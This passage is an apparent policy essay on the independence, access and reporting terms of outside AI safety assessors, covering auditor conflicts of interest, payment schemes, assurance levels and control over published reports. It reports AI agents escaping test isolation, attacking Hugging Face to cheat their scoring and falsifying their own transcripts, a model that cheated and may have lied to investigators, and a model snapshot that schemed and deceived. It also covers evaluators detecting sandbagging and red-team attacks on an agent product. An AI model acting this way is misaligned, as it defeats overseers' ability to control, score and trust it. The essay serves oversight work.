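The evidence on credit ratings is stronger than the case of one disgraced firm, because researchers could compare raters paid by different parties. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by bond issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as one would expect if that business affects judgement. In another 2011 study, Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged a class of complex securities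 more accurately than the team that issued the ratings, which was closer to the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgements also predicted later downgrades, so the agency evidently had staff who could rate these securities more accurately.

In 2008 New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies agreed that issuers would have to pay for ratings upfront, which makes it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee after an unwelcome result. OpenAI's rule that payment to assessors never depends on their findings has much the same effect, but neither arrangement protects an assessor's chance of getting the next contract.

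### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an outside environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor. For the plants Duflo and colleagues studied, the auditor was a private firm that was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollution, and report to both the plant and the state regulator.

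The formal safeguards were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed inaccurate reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and plant operators all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Auditors and plant operators said that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Even the average price was well below the cost of a proper audit for most plants, so auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

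Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement for two years. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for an audit, and in each region randomly chose half for a treatment with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor drawn at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
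- An independent technical agency revisited a random sample of plants without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew that the chance of such a "backcheck" was 20%.
- At the start of the second year, auditors learned that their pay would now depend on how accurate the backchecks showed them to be.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the same agencies also made unannounced visits to a random sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

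Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention than a sudden drop to very low readings. Auditors in the treatment group were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. This was a fall of about 80%, which implies that roughly 6% of their reports were still false. Plants in the treatment group then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

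Some auditors worked in both groups at once, and the same auditors reported less truthfully when the plant had chosen and paid them. Licensing to keep out bad auditors would not have been enough in Gujarat, because the auditors were capable of accurate work but the arrangement discouraged it.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant in the treatment group received all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy improved reporting further in the second year. A government that copied only the random assignment, or only the central pool, could not be sure of a similar result.

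### What carries over to AI

The conflict is much the same in AI, since the assessed company usually chooses the assessor and often offers to pay it. The comparison of the same auditors under different arrangements should therefore worry anyone who relies on assessors' good character. But the 80% improvement is a poor forecast for AI. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and there are several reasons to expect a different result in AI.

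A second team can measure a factory's pollution and compare it with a legal limit. Some AI evaluations can be checked in a similar way. If the developer preserves the exact version of the model, a second assessor can repeat a fixed test more precisely than a technician can remeasure a factory whose emissions vary from day to day. Other evaluations depend on judgement, as METR's did when it had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. Paying assessors for agreeing with a second test could penalise honest differences in method, and it would encourage assessors to use whatever method everyone else used. Pay for accuracy is therefore more suitable for rerunning and rescoring fixed tests than for judging whether a company's safety decisions were sound.

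Random assignment also requires enough qualified evaluators. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many audit firms, but only a few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon. If only three were qualified, each would evaluate the same developer again within a few years, and the developer would learn what to expect from each. Random assignment would still stop the developer from picking its favourite, but it would do less to stop evaluators and developers from becoming familiar with each other.

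Gujarat's regulator could also force a plant to accept an auditor, because a plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Under a voluntary arrangement such as the White House accord, a developer that disliked its assigned assessor could withdraw. Assigning assessors to AI developers therefore requires a law that obliges developers to admit them. The law probably also needs to set a minimum amount of time and access, because a developer could otherwise make an assessor's work impossible without formally refusing it.

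The plants' response to better reports may be the hardest part to reproduce in AI. They cut pollution because they expected the regulator to act on the reports, and Gujarat's regulator did impose penalties surprisingly often. Few laws yet impose consequences when an AI model is found to be dangerous. Better incentives for assessors could therefore make their reports more honest without changing what developers do.

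### Who should choose and pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By their 2025 figures, that would be about $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies, roughly what an S&P 500 company pays for its financial audit. Five developers paying at those rates would give the fund $50 million to $250 million. However, two companies training equally powerful models could pay very different amounts, because some developers rent much of their computing power and rent may not count as capital spending.

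The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial money and convene the founding members, but Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They also suggest minimum qualifications for assessors and rotating assessors after a fixed period. The fund would end the direct commercial tie between a developer and its assessor. But if contributions were voluntary, developers could jointly threaten to leave a fund that kept choosing strict assessors. The fund's managers would then have a reason to avoid upsetting contributors, much as assessors do now. A compulsory levy would remove that threat.

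Siegel-Singh proposes that governments contribute as well, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea of a pool. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and large customers that use AI in high-stakes work. They recommend more research before anyone settles on a payment model, because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work. That is a reasonable argument for waiting to settle the details, but a weaker one for letting developers choose their assessors in the meantime, because the evidence from Gujarat and the rating agencies also counts against that arrangement.

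California's November 2026 report suggests that the state consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors. This would deal directly with the gap between r<sub>0</sub> and r<sub>1</sub>, provided that the officials don't prefer mild reports. But officials in a state that depends on AI companies for tax revenue or political support might prefer them, and could quietly stop calling on an assessor whose findings caused trouble. A random draw from a published list of qualified assessors would leave less room for favouritism. Each specialism would need its own draw, so that virologists aren't assigned to cyberattack tests.

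Regular rotation of assessors is a milder measure. In the last year that the rules allow, an assessor has no next contract with that client to protect, so r<sub>0</sub> and r<sub>1</sub> are both zero. But Gujarat's three-year limit on audit firms didn't prevent false reports, probably in part because a lenient firm could expect other plants to hire it. Rotation in AI would also replace people who had spent years learning how a developer's systems work, when few others could take over.

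An assessor can instead refuse fees, as METR does. This removes one reason to please the developer and requires no new law. But only groups with generous donors can do it, and Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic support too unpredictable to fund the whole field. Refusing fees also leaves developers in control of access, so a legal right to examine models would probably do more for METR's independence than any change in how developers pay other assessors.

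### Shares, jobs and other services

An organisation with no financial tie to a developer may still employ people who have one. Many people who can test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and those companies often pay partly in shares. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees usually can't sell these shares until some time has passed. Someone who leaves OpenAI to become an assessor may therefore still own part of the company. A complete ban on assessors holding shares in developers would exclude her from the profession for reasons she can't control. Barring her only from assessing OpenAI would be fairer, although her report on a rival could also affect the value of her shares.

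The prospect of a job with the developer can also affect a tester's independence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tester has a 20% chance of an offer that would earn her an extra $1 million over several years, and that signing a harsh report would halve that chance. Signing would cost her $100,000 on average, even if her employer refuses every fee. A waiting period before she can accept such a job makes the offer less valuable and puts time between it and the report, so the developer can't use it as a reward as easily.

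Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction. They also call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for standard contract terms that would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. In such a small field, a waiting period would leave a tester who had assessed every leading developer unable to take an industry job for a year, and assessors might have to pay their staff more to compensate.

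California's legislators considered waiting periods before and after an audit but kept only the one before. The April 2025 version of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The final act, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore seek and accept a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

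Legislators also loosened the rule for people who audit a former employer. The early version barred an auditor from auditing any company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. The final act applies this bar only to individuals who had material responsibility for, or a material part in, what the audit examines. A former engineer on a developer's safety filter could not audit the filter within a year of leaving, but a former member of the developer's sales team could. The change is sensible because it leaves more people available to do audits and still prevents the most obvious conflicts.

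The change to the rule on financial interests is harder to defend. The early version prohibited any financial interest in the audited company apart from the audit fee. The final version prohibits only an interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence, and reasonable payment for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest. This is more practical for an auditor whose pension fund owns a few Google shares, but auditors will have to decide for themselves, at least at first, how many shares are too many. The fee rule also means that AB 1405 allows the arrangement that worried Bauer-Kahan, in which the developer chooses and pays its auditor.

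The act forbids auditors to evaluate their own work. An assessor that designed a developer's tests could not later audit them. It could perhaps sell the developer unrelated advice, as Andersen did to Enron, if nobody would reasonably expect the income to affect its judgement. A stricter rule would prohibit all other paid work for an audited company, or cap it at a small share of the audit fee. This would be only a small burden on AI developers, because they can afford to hire somebody else for the advice.

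The Government Operations Agency can add professional standards, so it could restore the waiting period without a new statute. But those standards might not bind licensed accountants who do assurance work. These accountants satisfy the act's independence rules if they follow their own profession's code and standards, and the exemption extends to any standards the agency adds. Large accounting firms could therefore work under different rules from the specialist evaluators they compete with.

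Enforcement depends mainly on complaints. Anyone may report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the act protects the auditor's employees if they do so. The agency may investigate these reports, but the act doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of audits, so d will probably be low unless the agency decides to do more. The act also doesn't protect an auditor that reports pressure from a developer, which Koivula and Tlaie think a good system should do. California's November report comes closer by recommending that the state extend its AI whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees.

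### European criteria and the assessors' own standard

The EU has a broader rule for experts who work for the regulator. Outsiders whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act must meet the criteria in Article 68, which are expertise, the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively, and independence from "any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models. A tie to a competitor of the model's provider could therefore disqualify an expert, which AB 1405 does not expressly provide for. The Commission can draw these experts from the Act's scientific panel, whose members must publish a declaration of their interests and may not take instructions from anyone. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

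A strict reading of the EU's Article 68 could exclude most people with recent experience of frontier models, because so many have worked for a developer or held a contract with one. The article doesn't specify how long ago such a tie must have ended. The EU chooses the assessor only when it suspects a problem. Otherwise, developers find their own evaluators under the Code of Practice. Article 68 doesn't apply to those evaluators, who will do much of the ordinary testing.

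Assessors have also tried to set common terms through the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, SecureBio, Transluce and four other organisations founded in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, is voluntary but can still protect independence. If every credible assessor insists on the same conditions, a developer cannot avoid them by switching assessors, and each assessor is less likely to lose work by insisting on them. This works only as long as the forum's members provide most of the available assessments. A developer that dislikes AEF-1 could hire an accounting firm or a start-up that never adopted it, unless regulators refused to accept the result.

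### Donations and free computing power

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits, had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target when it launched. Some of the money came from employees of leading AI companies. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* quotes Brundage describing these donors as "people who know where the bodies are buried" and who want more accountability.

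He may be right about their motives, and an employee who gives her own money doesn't speak for her employer. But she probably owns shares in it. If several such donors provided much of an assessor's budget, the assessor would have reason to worry about how they would react to a report that lowered the value of those shares. By contrast, a foundation that believes AI could cause a catastrophe may be more willing to renew a grant after an alarming report than after a dull one. An assessor can reduce both problems by limiting how much it accepts from any one donor and by asking for multi-year grants, since a donor who has already committed the money has less influence over the next report.

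AVERI's other funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which might benefit commercially if audits became standard. Some people who worked on the AVERI paper are employed by assessors that would also benefit. The paper's argument for audits may still be correct, but readers should take these interests into account when weighing it.

Free computing power is a less obvious kind of support. METR used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI to investigate the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, The Next Web reports. METR could spend the credits only on using OpenAI's models, so they are a weaker temptation than cash. They still create dependence, because an assessor that relies on them can do only as much testing as the developer chooses to support. The best solution is to require the developer to supply a fixed amount of computing power to whichever assessor gets the job, so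 that the assessor owes the developer no gratitude for it.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for all these ties, and the more than 200 researchers and evaluators who signed the September letter asked companies to use evaluators that disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. California's SB 813 requires designated assessors to report annually on their funding, but according to Mondaq, these reports begin no sooner than 12 months after designation, so the first is unlikely to appear before mid-2028. Even then, a customer who learns that an assessor received $400,000 in credits can't tell how far to discount its conclusions, whereas an agency that assigns the work could use the same information to choose a different assessor.

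## What assessors must be able to see and say

Developers now have a large say in what assessors can examine and publish. This limits what even an assessor with no ties to the developer can judge, and what the public can learn from the assessment.

### Levels of access

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a scale of access to a model. With "black-box" access, the assessor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. "Grey-box" access adds some of its internal workings, and "white-box" access adds all of them. Assessors may also need things outside the model, such as training records and conversations with staff. Deeper access lets them check more claims, but it also exposes more information that a rival or thief would want.

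An assessor using the public interface tests the product that customers use. One reproducible failure is enough to prove that a safeguard fails. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's evaluation centre, attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, after early access had taught the centre's staff how the system worked. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using, and that their attack worked about half the time. But failed attacks can't prove that a product is safe, and public testing can't reach a model that the developer uses only internally. Testing through the public interface reveals almost none of the developer's secrets, but the assessor's test questions pass through the developer's computers, and the developer could train its next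 model to answer them.

An interface without safeguards lets an assessor estimate the worst a model could do if a user got around the filters or a thief stole the model. Comparing results with the filters on and off also shows how much protection they add. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute versions with some restrictions lifted for its work on biological misuse, and the institute sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports. The main risk is that someone steals the assessor's login and gets a model that will help with weapons or hacking. The METR key that attackers stole in March 2026 would have been far more dangerous if it had given access to an unrestricted model instead of only public ones.

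An assessor who can read the notes a model writes before it answers can test claims about why the model did something, such as whether it gave a wrong answer through ignorance or on purpose. A bad intention written in the notes is strong evidence that the model had it, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that it didn't, because a model may act on something it never writes down. Developers also regard the notes as valuable. In August 2026, to protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let METR publish only thirty of the more than one hundred excerpts of raw reasoning in METR's private report.

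An assessor with access to the model's weights and activations can also study the values the network computes from its weights as it handles a particular input, which are its activations. The assessor could look for a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept such as "this is a test", suppress it, and see whether the model then behaves differently. That might help show whether the model is underperforming on purpose, which is often impossible to tell from its answers alone. An assessor that can also retrain the model can find out how easily an attacker could remove its safeguards.

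The activations of a large network are much harder to interpret than a microscope image, so Tlaie and Farrell make tools for inspecting a model's internals sound better than they are when they compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. Failing to find a hidden trigger for bad behaviour doesn't prove that there isn't one. The assessor also doesn't need its own copy of the weights, and leaking them would do the most damage. It can instead run its analysis indirectly on the developer's system, which Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access. Secure hardware could keep the assessor's tests confidential too.

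Information about training can show whether test questions leaked into the training data, or whether training rewarded behaviour that the developer says it discourages. Records of computing use can also reveal a model that the developer didn't mention. If a developer's chips did 100 units of work in a year and its declared activities explain only 80, it has to explain the other 20. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such accounting is technically hard, so less thorough audits would have to rely on the developer's own account. A rival could learn from these records how to build a similar model, and the training data may include personal information that privacy law protects.

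Staff and internal documents are the best evidence for claims about the organisation. If a developer says that nobody can release a model that fails a certain test, an assessor can read the approval records and ask engineers what happens when a deadline is close. Such access may expose security weaknesses and private disagreements. An assessor that works for several developers could also pass one developer's plans to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean teams" used in company mergers, whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest.

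An assessor checking whether a company followed its release procedure will learn more from approval records than from model weights. Lawmakers should therefore first decide which claims assessors should check, then require the access needed to check them, which will sometimes be less than full access.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, audit length and auditor independence in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level indicates how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is, since an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

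| Level | Typical access | Duration | Rough cost | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Interface to several versions, with reasoning visible and safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | Months at least | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
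| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

The auditor trusts the company less at each higher level. At AAL-1 it mostly accepts the company's formal statements. It might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 it relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, for example by rerunning some of the developer's own tests, but it still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. An AAL-3 auditor watches major training runs and release decisions as they happen. AAL-4 is for situations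 where the auditor must assume that the company will cheat if it can, such as a treaty between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They suggest that "most advanced" could mean companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they judged that the industry could reach AAL-2 by the middle of the year if it invested in methods and in protecting secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but were uncertain about both dates.

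AAL-1 is a low minimum. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some standards in other fields wouldn't count it as an audit at all, yet SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra were shorter than even a usual AAL-1 audit. AAL-1 would also suit Illinois poorly, because the auditor there must establish whether a developer did what its safety framework promised, and an AAL-1 audit can't detect differences between documents and practice. An Illinois auditor will need something closer to AAL-2, at least for the promises it checks. The cost estimates are very uncertain and may be too low for complicated cases. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits in six days on a single incident, excluding salaries.

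### METR and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack software. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Most seem to have been looking for information about the program that scored their test so that they could cheat.

OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who joined them under contract. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they saw and the terms of their access.

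METR took no fee, but OpenAI supplied the computing credits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data.

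OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and at first provided about 80 transcripts, then 200 more. To check whether these were enough, the investigators picked messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the writer of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then shared a much larger set of transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a likely source.

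They concluded that the agents in the larger set were responsible for well over 95% of the messages. That is slightly too confident for a sample of 100, which is compatible with a true share just under 95%, but the improvement was still very large. They did not learn that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts until the third visit, when they had the fuller data.

An assessor who had stopped after the first visit could have written an honest report that left this out. A carefully chosen fraction of the evidence can be less informative than it seems, so an assessor needs a way to measure how much it hasn't seen. The investigators had no right to the missing transcripts. After the first visit, they proposed a broader set but offered to go ahead without it. OpenAI at first accepted that offer because collecting everything would take substantially longer. The investigators got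 most of the data because OpenAI later changed its mind.

More data also meant that nobody could read it all in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. They found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them. The Next Web reports that Greenblatt called the effort a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. The obvious improvement is to repeat part of the analysis with a model from another company, although that would mean letting a competitor's product read OpenAI's transcripts.

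The agreed scope left out several important matters. OpenAI set the period that the investigation covered, and its agents continued to break into its systems after that period ended. The investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the planned repairs would prevent another one. They also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They did consider whether agents had altered the collected messages, and thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

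The investigation therefore gives a good account of what the agents did but very little evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed the cause. According to The Decoder, METR had said beforehand that a full inquiry should try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and test the proposed remedies, which could take weeks or months. Six days of access was not enough for that, however cooperative OpenAI's staff were.

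### Assessors inside the developers

An embedded assessor works inside a developer for longer and has continuing access to staff, systems and unreleased models. It can watch a model during training, when developers may already be using early versions, and return to a question when new evidence appears. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to embed independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 12 September Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

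Anthropic has since brought in staff from Accenture's AI business, Faculty, whom it pays directly, and six METR employees. CNBC (2026) quotes Anthropic as admitting that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Each company will have to settle these points with its evaluators by contract, so two companies can both claim to have embedded assessors under quite different terms for access and reporting.

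OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. They will see some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the division of work:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
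- METR will carry out two assessments of alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after the main training.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it discovers.

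Goodfire's job is closer to second-party work for a client than to independent assessment. Apollo's is more clearly independent. Six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports, which will include the questions they couldn't assess. They will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider who could only use the models through an interface could partly test the claim about strong tests, but checking the other three requires training records, internal logs or monitoring systems.

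The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that these terms don't fulfil Altman's promise. OpenAI's own description supports him, since it offers access to some resources, according to the needs of a project, which is less than an employee has. If an unexpected lead points to a neighbouring project, an embedded assessor may first have to show that it falls within their contract, whereas an employee on a safety team can follow it. OpenAI calls this a first phase and says it fulfils its commitments under the White House accord, which were much weaker than Altman's promise. OpenAI could still expand the arrangement to match that promise, but nothing obliges it to.

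### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded assessors depend on staff who will talk to them. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

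Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers said in a joint letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

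OpenAI rejects their account. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says the breach went beyond what they described in their letter, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers shared something with an assessor because they thought their job required it, but company policy prohibited it.

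Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. The November agreement is evidence against that. The effect on other staff is harder to observe. In a post that CNBC quoted, Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI might search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If that fear is common, assessors will hear less from the people who could best tell them where to look, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

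Contracts could reduce the problem by stating which employees may speak to an assessor and what they may share. They could also protect anyone who stays within those terms. Written terms would protect OpenAI's secrets too, because an employee who broke them could not plausibly claim to have misunderstood them.

### Who controls the published report

Developers have good reasons to read a report before publication. A report on how a model escaped its test could help somebody repeat the attack, and it may describe a method that competitors don't know. The developer should also be able to correct anything the assessor misunderstood. But a developer with the right to remove secrets can also use it to remove criticism, because much of the evidence for criticism is secret.

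In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood were allowed to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. To limit the harm from such removals, the investigators stated on the front page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. An assessor can use such a statement to warn readers about a gap without revealing what is missing.

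The statement can't make the remaining text easy to check. For example, the investigators first estimated that technical resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents joined the message exchange. They thought this overstated the loss of activity, which they put at 3% to 4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers have to take the lower figure on trust. Little depends on that figure, but OpenAI could have removed the reasoning behind a more important one under the same terms.

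OpenAI also commented on matters other than secrets, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They write in a footnote that they rely on good relations with companies and didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. The footnote is stronger evidence of pressure than assessors' general remarks to legislators, because it concerns a particular report. The investigators deserve credit for disclosing this influence, since readers couldn't have seen it in the finished text.

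Apollo has negotiated better terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing rumours as fact, but it could also prevent it from publishing a true account that no documents support. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

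According to Jefferson Public Radio, the more than 200 researchers and evaluators who signed the September 2026 letter asked for full editorial control and for several evaluation groups to have the same access as a company's own safety employees. They also asked for industry standards and limits on conflicts of interest.

OpenAI's November agreements meet the demand for several groups, but each group has a different subject, so they won't necessarily check one another's work. The agreements also describe less access than employees have. Apollo's terms come close to editorial control over conclusions, but not over the evidence readers would need to judge them. Full editorial control would let an assessor publish a dangerous method or a trade secret, and few developers would open their systems on those terms. A workable contract would let the developer remove only material in categories listed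 in advance, and would leave conclusions, emphasis and tone to the assessor.

The developer and assessor may still disagree about whether a passage belongs in one of those categories. At present the developer usually wins, since it can withhold permission to publish and the assessor wants to be invited back. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a shorter version. The Illinois law and California's November plan both give officials an unredacted version. An official who can compare it with the public version will notice if a developer has removed a criticism and called it a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. Developers would then gain more by showing the assessor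 a bad result and explaining it than by hiding it.

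## What an evaluation record contains and where it can be changed

An evaluation record is everything that documents an evaluation, from the settings of the first run to the last correction of the published report. With a complete record, a second assessor can repeat the test, and an investigator can find out whether anyone changed the result. OpenAI removed METR's reasons for one estimate from the public version of the Hugging Face report, so readers of that version can't check the estimate, but someone with the full record could.

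### The parts of a full record

| Part | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | Shows which saved version the assessor tested, and whether customers got the same one |
| Dates | Show whether the results came before the release decision, and whether a rule changed after the results |
| Test set and its version | Lets a second assessor use the same tasks, since publishers correct and replace tests |
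| Harness | Shows how the software presented tasks and collected answers |
| Prompts | Show what the model was told to do, including any hints |
| Tools | Show whether the model could search the web, run code or use other programs |
| Budget | Shows whether the model failed a task or ran out of time, attempts or tokens |
| Every run, including failures | Gives the total against which to count the successes |
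| Transcripts | Show whether the model solved a task, refused it or cheated |
| Scoring rules | Let a reader recalculate the score, or try a different rule |
| Exclusions | List the runs the assessor left out, with the reason for each |
| Drafts | Show how the findings changed before publication, and at whose request |
| Final report | States the conclusions and the limits of the work |
| Later corrections | Tell people who relied on the first version what was wrong with it |

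METR reported three results for GPT-5.6 Sol that differed only in how it counted cheating, which shows why the scoring rules and transcripts matter. A reader given only one of those figures wouldn't know there was anything to dispute, but with the transcripts they could check which runs involved cheating and calculate another result themselves.

Storage limits rarely justify an incomplete record. If each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to five million tokens, at about four bytes per token, they would take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Secrecy is a better reason for caution, because transcripts may contain dangerous methods or reveal how a developer trains its models. Those risks justify storing the record securely, perhaps with a regulator, but not deleting parts of it.

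### Testing one model and releasing another

The record can be wrong from the start if the assessor tests a different model from the one customers get. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, and advertised a second-place score on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score came from Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, an unreleased version that Meta had tuned for conversation. When LMArena ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

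Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and its announcement had mentioned an "experimental chat version". LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and tightened its submission rules. Meta also denied a separate rumour that it had trained the model on test questions. On this evidence, the votes were genuine, but Meta presented them as a score for a different model from the one tested. Printing the exact model identifier next to the score would have made the mismatch obvious on the first day.

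LMArena measures what people like, but the same thing could happen in a safety test if a developer gave the assessor a cautious version and then released one that refuses less. The two versions could also differ for innocent reasons, because developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. Apollo Research advised Anthropic against releasing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. A reader commenting on Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) thought it strange that Anthropic hadn't hired Apollo again to test the final version. Anthropic did at least publish Apollo's warning and say that it concerned an early snapshot, so readers could see that the result didn't describe the released model.

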